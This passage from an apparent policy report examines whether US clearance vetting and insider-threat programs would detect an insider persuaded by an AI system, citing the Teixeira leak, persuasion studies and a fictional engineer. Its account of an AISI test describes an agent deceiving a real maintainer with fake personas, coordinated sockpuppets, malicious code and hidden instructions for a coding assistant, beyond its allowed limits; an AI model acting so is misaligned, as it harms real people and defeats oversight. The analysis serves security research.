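- On quiet nights, Teixeira's three-person crew was alone in the building, mainly to answer telephones and watch the air conditioning. Someone on the crew could print a large number of documents without anyone noticing.
- Disciplining airmen on federal duty meant coordinating with a squadron in Maryland, so supervisors had a reason to write an informal memo instead.
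- Staff followed one another through secure doors and did not always lock their classified terminals.

Inspectors held sessions with 199 members of the wing, and 80 percent thought the security training was ineffective. They wanted group discussions instead of a slot on a crowded annual training day.

The findings suggest fairly ordinary remedies, such as one clear route for reports, controls on printing and more supervision at night. The most interesting remedy concerns the "need to know" rule. Clinton's 1995 order makes whoever hands information over responsible for applying this rule. The Inspector General considered this inadequate now that people can find so much on a network themselves, and pointed to the stricter rule for some Top Secret material, which lets people acquire only what their job requires. If every agency applied the stricter rule to all classified information, a recruit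 would break it by seeking out documents her job didn't require, even before she passed any on.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). The wing's commander lost his post. Teixeira pleaded guilty to all six counts, the Justice Department announced, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024. She told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

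These airmen did not fully report a man who kept reading secrets after two orders to stop, so they probably would not have reported a colleague for being too impressed by a chatbot.

### When each guideline could apply

Adjudicators had plenty to use once they heard about Teixeira's conduct. The engineer who is only talking to an AI system is a harder case. Six guidelines could apply to her without a foreign tie, in addition to Guideline F, which covers debt and unexplained wealth.

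| Guideline | While she is only talking to the AI | Once she does something forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | Sympathy or association with people who use illegal means against the government | Taking part in sabotage, espionage or sedition |
| E: Personal Conduct | Conduct that leaves her open to manipulation; other adverse information about her | Lying to investigators; releasing protected information; a pattern of broken rules |
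| I: Psychological Conditions | Behavior that may indicate a condition affecting her judgment | The same |
| K: Handling Protected Information | Nothing | Looking at, copying, storing or disclosing information without authorization |
| L: Outside Activities | Paid or volunteer work for certain organizations or people | Failing to report an outside activity when the rules require it |
| M: Use of Information Technology | Nothing | Misusing a computer system or the data in it |

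Guidelines K and M are the easiest to apply, because an adjudicator does not have to know who the recruiter is or why the insider helped. ODNI's text covers disclosure to a "personal or business contact" or to the media. It also covers storing secret files on an unauthorized device, even if nobody else ever opens them.

Guideline M also covers some favors that the SEAD 3 duty to report elicitation does not: installing software without permission, changing or destroying data, blocking access to a system, and using one system to break into another. An AI system trying to get more computing power or network access would probably have to ask for something on this list. Guideline M would not cover the engineer if she only argued in a meeting against shutting the AI down, because she would not be misusing anything.

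**Guideline E** looks more promising for the period before she has broken a rule. It covers personal conduct that would leave her open to exploitation, manipulation or threats by any "individual or group", not only a foreign intelligence entity. ODNI's first example is an activity that could damage someone's personal, professional or community standing if it became known.

Suppose the engineer has told her AI companion about an affair that she is hiding from her husband. The affair would meet this condition if it left her open to manipulation. Whether the AI counts as an "individual" would matter little, because a hacker or an employee of the company could read the conversations and use them against her. Now suppose she has no secrets, but the AI has persuaded her that officials are concealing a danger. She may be much more likely to leak, but the guideline requires something she did or concealed,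 and an adjudicator would have nothing of that kind to point to.

Guideline E also has a catch-all for credible adverse information that no other guideline explicitly covers. It applies if that information, together with everything else, suggests that she may not protect secrets properly. If she told a friend that she would hand over files as soon as the AI asked, that would surely be enough to act on. If she only said that the AI made sense, that probably wouldn't be enough, although an adjudicator who still had doubts about her would have to resolve them against her.

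**Guideline L** is the least obvious of the six and may be the most useful. It covers work for a foreign government or foreign national, and also employment or volunteer service with any "foreign, domestic, or international organization or person" that analyzes, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. That includes work for an American think tank or an American blogger who writes about missiles.

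Read literally, this might even describe Teixeira's Discord group, which discussed geopolitics and wars. But chatting with friends is not employment or service, although running the group for them would come closer.

If the engineer spent an evening a week checking articles for an AI system's campaign against a new missile, she would be doing volunteer service. It would be easy to call the campaign an organization if other people were involved, but if the AI ran it alone, the adjudicator would again have to decide whether software can be an "organization or person". A campaign for animal welfare, or for the legal rights of AI systems, would fall outside ODNI's list of subjects unless it touched on defense or protected technology.

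**Guideline A** is broader than its title suggests. It disqualifies people for sympathy with terrorists or violent revolutionaries, and also for sympathy with people who use "any other illegal or unconstitutional means" to influence the government. Leaking classified documents to change a policy is an illegal means of influencing the government. If an AI system already had human followers who were leaking documents for this purpose, the engineer's sympathy for them could count against her before she had leaked anything.

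An adjudicator should be reluctant to read the guideline that broadly, because anyone who admires a famous leaker could then lose her clearance, a standard close to the association criteria of 1953. The guideline also requires sympathy with "persons or organizations", so agreeing with an AI that had no followers might not count. That reading would also have added little in Teixeira's case. He seems to have been showing documents to his friends rather than trying to change a policy, and Guideline K already covered what he did.

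**Guideline I** lets an adjudicator consider behavior that may indicate an emotional, mental or personality condition, even without a diagnosis. ODNI's examples include paranoid, impulsive and bizarre behavior. Prosecutors cited online messages in which Teixeira talked about killing large numbers of people. Those messages would have been a good reason to consult a psychologist if anyone in the clearance system had seen them. A clearance holder's belief that a chatbot was sending her secret instructions through the television would also be a good reason to consult one.

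But most people persuaded by an AI system will not be ill. The adjudicator should consult a government-accepted mental health professional, and an honest one would often have to say that the engineer is healthy and has a strong opinion.

### How far good intentions help

Teixeira's lawyers argued that he had wanted to educate his friends about world events, not to harm the United States. Someone who leaked for an AI system's cause would probably make a better case, because she might sincerely believe that she was saving lives.

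No mitigating condition in Guideline K excuses a deliberate disclosure on the grounds that the person meant well. The conditions cover people who responded well to counseling or retraining, had poor training or instructions, or made an honest mistake and promptly reported it. Teixeira could have cited poor training or instructions to mitigate his reading habits, given the briefings and the confusion about need to know, but that would not have helped him with the posting.

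Other guidelines are a little kinder to a person with good motives:

- Under Guideline A, it helps if she did not know that a group's aims were unlawful and left when she found out. It also helps if her involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.
- Humanitarian involvement counts in her favor under Guideline A too, but only if US law permits it.
- Under Guideline M, she can argue that a misuse was minor and "solely in the interest of organizational efficiency and effectiveness". This might cover an engineer who installed an AI tool to speed up her team's work.
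- Under Guideline E, she can show that she has taken steps to make herself less vulnerable, for example by telling her husband about the affair.
- Under Guideline L, she can stop the outside activity once someone tells her that it conflicts with her duties.

Adjudicators must also consider motivation, one of the nine whole-person factors. A good motive does not necessarily help, because another factor is the likelihood that the conduct will recur. Someone who leaked a document because she thought it was right, and still thinks so, has given the adjudicator good reason to expect that she will do it again. She may be a worse risk than someone who sold a document to pay a debt, has since paid it and regrets the sale, even if she gets more sympathy.

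Guideline L's mitigating condition is the most helpful for someone in the early stages of recruitment. Her security office must know that she volunteers for a website before it can tell her to stop, but it can do so without accusing her of disloyalty. If she stops, she has a good chance of keeping her clearance.

### What continuous vetting can detect

Now that the government has ended nearly all periodic reinvestigations, it relies on continuous vetting to find out about changes in a clearance holder's life. By early 2025 agencies had reportedly enrolled everyone in national security positions, according to GAO. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and of public records, which can produce seven types of alert:

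- terrorism
- foreign travel
- financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- eligibility

No one loses a clearance because of an alert alone. DCSA first checks whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, since the record might belong to someone else with the same name. If it is, investigators and adjudicators gather the facts. They may work with the person to fix the problem, and in some cases DCSA suspends or revokes the clearance. If the police arrested the engineer for drunk driving again, DCSA could learn of it within days instead of years later, at her next reinvestigation. One source of these alerts is Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests (ClearanceJobs, *Continuous Vetting Rap Back Program Update*).

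The Performance Accountability Council reports that the system's alerts continue to produce useful information that neither the clearance holder nor anyone else had reported. But at the Department of Homeland Security, 92 percent of more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter were low-risk and 2 percent were high-risk, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The department took an average of 13 days to review them.

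DCSA's backlog of alerts awaiting follow-up investigation tripled between April and June 2026, from about 9,000 to 27,000. At a meeting in September, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts were preventing staff from moving to new jobs. DCSA said it has trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency is experimenting with AI to speed up background checks and quotes an official who described letting AI make "little tiny decisions" and then taking them to a human.

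DCSA confirmed the new arrangement for contractors in an announcement on May 19, 2026, which replaced guidance from August 2022. A contractor's next questionnaire is now due five years after the date of the last one. The checks themselves have changed less. The government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, and people in national security positions are still in the second. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to the third in fiscal year 2028, if the necessary software is ready. In its main report for the same quarter, the council rated the government's progress on managing risk "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

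The engineer might spend two years talking to an AI system every night and come to trust it more than her employer. If she paid her bills, stayed in the country and had no further trouble with the police, and no one reported her, her file would probably contain a series of clean checks and whatever she chose to write on a form every five years.

Teixeira's reading habits would not have shown up either. He did the reading inside a secure building, and no credit bureau or police force had any record of it. His posts might have been easier to find, but continuous vetting did not draw on social media as of September 2024, according to Biometric Update. Officials were then considering checks of public profiles, but DCSA's current list of alerts has no such category. Those checks would still miss a private group like his, or a conversation with a chatbot.

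In one respect, continuous vetting may be worse than the old system at detecting persuasion. A reinvestigation for a Top Secret clearance included interviews with the clearance holder and people who knew her. The interviews were years apart and people could lie in them, but an investigator did ask a friend or colleague whether she had changed. Under continuous vetting, an investigator normally asks only after an alert.

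### What insider-threat programs monitor

Agencies watch what people do on classified computers, but under a separate system. In 2011, Barack Obama ordered them to set up insider-threat programs, and in November 2012 he issued national minimum standards for those programs. The order followed Chelsea Manning's leak of hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Edward Snowden's leak from the National Security Agency came in 2013. Both said they acted in the public interest, and there is no public evidence that a foreign service recruited either of them.

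The standards require an agency to be able to monitor users' activity on its classified networks. Insider-threat staff must also have access to records that different offices would not otherwise share. These include security offices' reports of violations, foreign contacts and travel; computer staff's print logs and records of unauthorized removable drives; and personnel offices' disciplinary files and requests for permission to do outside work. Agencies must train cleared employees to recognize and report warning signs. The training must take place within 30 days of an employee being hired or given access, and every year after that.

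The insider threat standards do not require a foreign tie. They define an insider threat as someone using authorized access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", and the harm includes unauthorized disclosure and damage to an agency's resources as well as espionage. If an engineer downloads files from projects she does not work on, an analyst can investigate without knowing who wants them.

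Practice at the Cape Cod wing fell far short of the standards. More than nine years after Obama issued them, the wing's night crew could still print Top Secret documents without any monitoring of the print jobs. The Air Force had a central office for combining warning signs from computer monitoring, personnel files, police and medical staff, but an airman's report had to pass through the wing's security office and then a liaison at the major command to reach it. In Teixeira's case, the wing's security office received only the watered-down version. The Inspector General found that early and accurate reports would have allowed the central office to use all its capabilities.

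A well-run program would probably have caught Teixeira earlier, because a computer technician who keeps opening intelligence reports is behaving unusually for his job. It might also catch the engineer if she began collecting files for an AI system. Catching her before then would be much harder, because she would talk to the AI on her own phone, outside the agency networks that the program monitors. And if the AI asked for something she worked on every day, she might never have to open an unusual file.

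## What AI systems have done to win people over

There seems to be no public case of an AI system persuading a clearance holder to break a security duty. But AI systems have done some of what a recruiter would need to do. In a British test, one invented two programmers to get a favor from a stranger. In experiments, several have changed people's minds about politics and conspiracies. And when OpenAI withdrew a popular model, some users campaigned to get it back.

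### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two practice networks used for a hacking exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise, some of them aimed at real people.

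Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The test conditions made this more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it does to measure what a model can do at most.
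- In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.
- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

The faulty instructions do not fully explain this behavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI's security team found out on July 28, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

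### What the maintainer saw

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a small software project on the website GitHub was connected to its exercise. Anyone could propose a change to the project, but a human maintainer had to approve it.

The maintainer saw a proposal from a user called miraholt31 to fix a crash. The user claimed to have done "a quick self-review" and said they believed the change was ready. The change contained hidden code for installing malicious software.

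Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student from the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the problem and posted a public warning. The first user denied it, then claimed the suspicious code was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second user vouched for the change. She called herself Lena Brandt and said she was an engineer from Germany, according to 字母榜's *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), a Chinese article about Demir. The first user thanked her for her "independent verification".

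| | What the maintainer could see | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asking | A volunteer programmer | An AI agent in a British government test |
| Who supported the request | A German engineer who used the software | The same agent |
| What they wanted | Approval of a small repair | Approval of malicious code |
| The reason they gave | The program crashed | The agent was looking for a way to finish its exercise |
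| Who objected | A student | A student |

The model planned to post the second user's comment a few minutes after the first user's reply so that the two would not look coordinated, according to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report. The model also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented names.

The maintainer refused the change, but Demir began to doubt his conclusion after the second user also disagreed with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude, another Anthropic model, to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. He did not know he had been arguing with an AI until AISI investigated.

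### How close this came to recruitment

Like Dickson Yeo, the agent used a false identity and a request that looked harmless. But Yeo spent months gaining people's trust and paid them, while the agent offered no money, friendship or cause. It tried to trick the maintainer rather than win him over. Approving changes was also a normal part of the maintainer's role, so he could have given the agent what it wanted without breaking any duty.

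But if two apparent colleagues' recommendations tricked the engineer with the Secret clearance into approving a harmful change to a missile program, the damage would be the same as if she had intended it. The agent also asked for a favor rather than information, and the duty to report elicitation mostly doesn't cover requests like that.

What the incident implies about AI systems with goals of their own is less clear, because AISI set the goal and the agent chose only the means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made this point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that people who deliberately equip agents to do harm are the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers had taken routes that nobody authorized,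 even though the companies had strong incentives to prevent this.

Mitchell is right that AISI asked for hacking. But the institute did not ask the system to invent a German engineer, and nobody in the British government wanted the malicious code accepted. So an AI system can approach people under false identities for a purpose no government has, even if it has no cause of its own and is only trying to finish a task.

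In August, AISI was not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) later reported that the agent carried on even after receiving information that its targets were real, and that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". In October, AISI (2026) also concluded that the episode was partly due to failures of alignment, meaning that a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation with them.

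One failed attempt in unusual conditions is weak evidence of how often AI systems would do this elsewhere, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It is also weak evidence of how easily people can be fooled, since the maintainer and Demir were both careful. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

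Part of that vigilance was possible only because the request was public. Demir, a stranger to the project, could object because he could read the proposal. If an AI system made its request in a private chat on the engineer's phone, no outsider could read it and object.

The agent also tried to get help without persuading anyone. It hid instructions where the maintainer's AI coding assistant might follow them, and it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A recruiter that could influence an insider's software this way might not need the insider's agreement.

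### How far AI can change people's minds

The agent in the AISI test relied mainly on lies about who was speaking. Other researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with skilled humans. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

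In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

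The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
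| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the coached round, they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

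An AI recruiter that poses as a human would have trouble using this advantage. If the supposed American in Ohio answered every message instantly with 300 words of facts, the engineer might well become suspicious. Writing like a person would remove most of the advantage, but the recruiter would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could talk to many people at once. An AI that was open about being an AI would not have to limit its speed or detail.

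The effects had faded by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

So a single conversation rarely makes a lasting convert. But a recruiter could have many conversations with the same person, and the engineer talks to her AI companion every night. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect, and that is probably the most important open question for recruitment.

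Labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it much less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to. That study covered only one model. If the result holds more widely, a security officer could make the engineer harder to persuade by warning her early that someone might be trying to win her over, even if the officer didn't know who it was.

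### Persuading people of a cover-up

The cause in the engineer's case, that officials are hiding a danger from the public, is more like a conspiracy theory than a British policy proposal. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. Participants rated how likely it was to be true before and afterwards, again from 0 to 100.

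In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o and had it argue for or against conspiracy theories, most of them false. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The ordinary version argued for the theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points.

Results for newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist this kind of use, but most had not.

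Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the effect to about 4.6 points but did not remove it, because the model could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively. A recruiter with real documents about a real danger might not need to mislead anyone. Nothing in these experiments would help a security officer tell an honest argument for leaking from a dishonest one, and either could lead to the same breach.

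The new beliefs were easy to reverse. A second AI conversation that went through the false claims one by one left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction took place in the same session, and the AI had the full transcript. A security officer would normally arrive much later and would not know what the engineer had been told. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, they could not measure how long the beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

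Participants also kept most of their new beliefs to themselves. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they were to share it. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion of people willing to post in favor of the theory by less than nine percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Arguments against a theory had a much larger effect on what people would post.

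This is good news for anyone worried about the spread of conspiracy theories, and it suggests that people often don't act on a change of belief. But that may make the change harder to detect in a system that relies on colleagues to notice it.

Adjudicators would also find it hard to identify vulnerable people by how much they use AI. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more easily, but frequent users were harder to persuade than others, so treating heavy chatbot use as a warning sign might single out the wrong people.

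### From a petition to a breach of duty

Experiments in which AI got people to do something are more relevant here than those in which it changed their beliefs, because believing something is not a security violation. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, raised them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

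Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 adults in Britain and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions for political causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

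Those are large effects for seven minutes. But the same researchers also asked people to click on a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause, a slightly tedious task. The AI conversation added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

Breaking a security duty is a much bigger step than signing a petition, which is legal, takes a minute, and is unlikely to get anyone fired. To copy classified files for an AI system, an engineer with a clearance would have to break rules she had been trained to follow, hide it from her colleagues, and risk years in prison. She would also have time to change her mind, since she couldn't copy the files from home during the conversation. The petition results can't be used to estimate how many people would go that far, and no ethics committee would let researchers find out by asking clearance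 holders to leak.

The experiments are more useful for understanding how a recruiter might work. Changing someone's opinion and getting her to act took different strategies. Factual arguments were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although they still worked. Encouraging people to plan how they would act, or building up from one commitment to the next, worked better. Human recruiters already do something similar when they ask for a harmless report before a secret one.

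AI also had most of its effect on signing among people who already supported the cause. A recruiter might therefore do better to look for insiders who agree with it than to convert those who don't. Ana Montes, the analyst who spied for Cuba, held opinions too common to concern an adjudicator, but a recruiter could have used them to identify her as someone to approach.

Average effects also matter less to a recruiter than to a campaigner, so a small average effect is not very reassuring. A campaign that wins over one person in 100,000 has failed. If a recruiter approached all 5.4 million people eligible for access to classified information and won over the same share, it would have 54 insiders. That rate is invented for illustration, and approaching so many people would be hard to keep secret, because every failed approach gives someone a chance to report it.

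### Attachment to GPT-4o

David Slater, who sent secrets to someone he had met on a dating site, seems to have acted partly out of affection. The persuasion experiments could not test the effect of affection, because the persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Some people have something like a relationship with a chatbot, and the clearest public evidence is what happened when OpenAI withdrew one.

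On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for more than a year, from ChatGPT. Users protested online, and some described losing a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and the company did. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and did not reverse its decision when users again protested and signed petitions. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's popularity, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

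GPT-4o users took public action to keep the system running, and their first attempt succeeded. This goes beyond what the experiments found, since nobody paid these users to take part and many of them cared a great deal. But there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organized the protests, and its users had their own reasons to want it back. They were mostly customers complaining to a company about a product, which violated no law or duty.

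In September 2025 the writer Adele Lopez collected public posts by people who had come to believe that a persona in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, was conscious. These users posted manifestos the chatbot had written, shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other chatbots, and campaigned for AI rights. They may be the closest known examples of people acting on an AI's behalf. The collection cannot show how common this is, and it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot had the idea first. None of the posts is known to have involved classified information.

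Attachment could matter most when the AI system itself is under threat. Suppose the engineer's employer used the same model that runs her companion app and planned to shut it down. It would be proper for her to argue against the plan in a meeting, but she might instead quietly leave a copy running. The AI might never have to ask her, since most of the recent American spies volunteered and someone afraid of losing a companion could do the same.

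## One recruitment attempt tested against every rule

The insiders in the real cases differ as much as their recruiters do. Yeo's recruits confided money troubles, unhappiness at work or trauma, Slater was apparently fond of his correspondent, and Teixeira acted without a recruiter. These differences make it hard to tell how much the rules depend on who the recruiter is. An invented case can keep the insider the same and change only the recruiter.

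Owen, a fictional 34-year-old engineer, tests missile parts for a defense contractor and has a Secret clearance. He pays his bills, has no relatives, friends or property abroad, and has no criminal record or secret that anyone could use against him. Like several of his colleagues, he suspects that his program's managers play down its safety problems.

Owen spends six months of evenings discussing those problems, until he believes the public should know about them. In nearly every version he ends up releasing a classified test report. Nobody pays him. The versions differ in whom he has been talking to:

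- A foreign officer: a human spy befriends Owen while posing as a Portuguese safety consultant. Owen knows that his friend is foreign but not whom he works for.
- A foreign service using an AI persona: the service's software plays "Claire", a safety researcher in Colorado. Owen believes she is human and American.
- An AI system with no state behind it: Owen gets exactly the same messages from Claire, but the system is pursuing a goal that its developers never intended.
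- An American company's assistant: Owen knows it is an AI. It argues that releasing the report would save lives, and asks him for it. In a variation, it asks for a favor that involves no protected information.
- The same assistant, asking for nothing: Owen talks the problem over with it, then decides on his own to release the report.

The two reporting columns in the table depend on what Owen knows, because he is the one who has to report. The guideline columns show how the guidelines would apply if an adjudicator had found out everything, which is an optimistic assumption.

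| Recruiter | Contact report | Elicitation report | Guideline B | Another guideline before he acts | A guideline after he acts | Continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign officer | Yes | Yes, once he asks for the report | Yes | K, if Owen hides the request | Yes | Only if Owen travels to meet him |
| Foreign service as Claire | Not unless Owen becomes suspicious | Yes, once she asks | Yes | K, if Owen hides the request | Yes | No |
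| Stateless AI as Claire | No | Yes, once she asks | Probably not | K, if Owen hides the request | Yes | No |
| Known AI assistant, wants the report | No | Probably | No | K, if Owen hides the request | Yes | No |
| Known AI assistant, wants another favor | No | No | No | Almost nothing | Depends on the favor | No |
| Known AI assistant, asks for nothing | No | No | No | Almost nothing | Yes | No |

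### The foreign officer

ODNI clearly had this kind of recruiter in mind, and its rules cover him well. Owen has to report the friendship because he knows the man is Portuguese, likes him and has told him about his own private life. When the man asks for the test report, Owen has to report the request too.

Several conditions in Guideline B would apply. Condition 7(h) fits best because it does not require Owen to have done anything wrong. It covers signs that representatives of a foreign country are trying to make someone more vulnerable. Separately, the contractor rules in the eCFR require his employer to report any contact suggesting that a cleared employee may be the target of "an intelligence service of another country".

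Most of this still depends on Owen. If he tells nobody, his security officer may hear nothing until the FBI notices the spy.

But Owen's silence would also count against him. The conditions ODNI lists under Guideline K include "any failure to comply with rules for the protection of classified or sensitive information". The duty to report a request for secrets seems to be such a rule. If so, Owen breaks it once he decides to keep the request to himself, before he leaks anything. This is true whoever asks for the report, though in practice an adjudicator would probably learn of the request and the leak at the same time.

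If the spy had passed as an American, Owen would have had no foreign contact to report, so part of the weakness in the other rows is not specific to AI.

### Claire, with and without a government behind her

Owen's experience is the same whether or not a foreign service is running Claire. He thinks she is an American friend, so he knows of no foreign contact to report. When she asks for the test report, he has to report the request, whoever she is.

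The difference is in Guideline B. If an adjudicator knows that a foreign service runs Claire, 7(h) can apply, because the officers running the software represent a foreign country. The adjudicator does not then have to decide whether software can be an "agent" of a foreign intelligence entity under 7(g).

If nobody runs Claire, 7(h) doesn't apply because no foreign representatives are involved, and 7(g) applies only if "foreign intelligence entity" is read in the less natural way. That leaves 7(d), on counterintelligence information, but Owen's lawyer would argue that it also concerns only foreign spies. These three provisions probably don't cover the recruitment attempt, though a judge could disagree.

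The government might never find out which Claire it was dealing with. Cervi (2019) ruled on a real case, *ISCR Case No. 18-00187*, in which nobody knew who an online contact was. The case concerned a 62-year-old industrial engineer who had held a clearance for 32 years. Around the time of his divorce, he met a woman called K on a dating site. She was supposedly an American on a business trip to Nigeria. They never met in person and spoke only twice by telephone, but they often texted between 2015 and 2018.

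K kept asking for money, for example to deal with visa problems. Western Union stopped the engineer's transfers because it suspected fraud, and then MoneyGram did the same. He switched to gift cards and then to deposits in other people's American bank accounts. At first he sent $10,000, but that required a federal form, so afterwards he sent no more than $6,000 at a time. In all he sent her about $169,000, much of it borrowed, and went bankrupt. He stayed in touch with her even after the government had sent him its formal list of concerns. He had told her where he worked and his job title. By the time of the hearing, he still had not told his security officer about her.

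Cervi thought K might well be foreign, and once called her an "unknown foreign person". But the government had charged the engineer only under Guidelines E and F, and Cervi denied him a clearance under both. Under Guideline E, Cervi cited vulnerability to manipulation, association with people involved in crime, and the catch-all for adverse information. He did not need to establish K's identity or nationality.

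So an adjudicator can act against someone whom a stranger has deceived online, even if the stranger is never identified. If K had been an AI system, the result would have been much the same, except perhaps for the finding about criminal associates.

The government's case against Owen would be much weaker, because he sent Claire no money and has no debts. It could still point out that he told a friend he has never met about his job and didn't mention her at work. Cervi counted both against the engineer. But plenty of reliable people have friends they know only online, and Owen had no duty to report an American one. Until Claire asks for the test report, an adjudicator would have trouble saying what he has done wrong.

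That could change if the friendship became a romance. Guideline D, on sexual behavior, covers written and electronic exchanges that leave a person open to coercion or exploitation. If Owen is married and sends Claire messages that he would hate his wife to see, he has a secret that he didn't have when the adjudicator cleared him. Neither Guideline D nor the similar condition in Guideline E requires Claire to be foreign, but nobody at work would know about the messages unless he or someone else disclosed them.

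### An AI assistant that asks for the report

If Owen knows he is talking to an American company's AI assistant, he has no foreign contact to report, and Guideline B does not apply. It is harder to say whether he must report the assistant's request for the test report.

Owen probably must report the request, because the duty to report requests for secrets does not depend on who makes them. It is less clear what counts as an attempt. AI assistants routinely invite people to attach documents without knowing whether they are classified. If Owen asks for help with a summary and the assistant replies that it would need to see the whole report, he could reasonably regard that as an ordinary feature of the product. If it tells him that lives depend on his sending a report it knows to be secret, that is enticement in the normal sense of the word. Many requests would fall between these two, and Owen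 would have to judge them himself after the assistant had spent six months winning him over.

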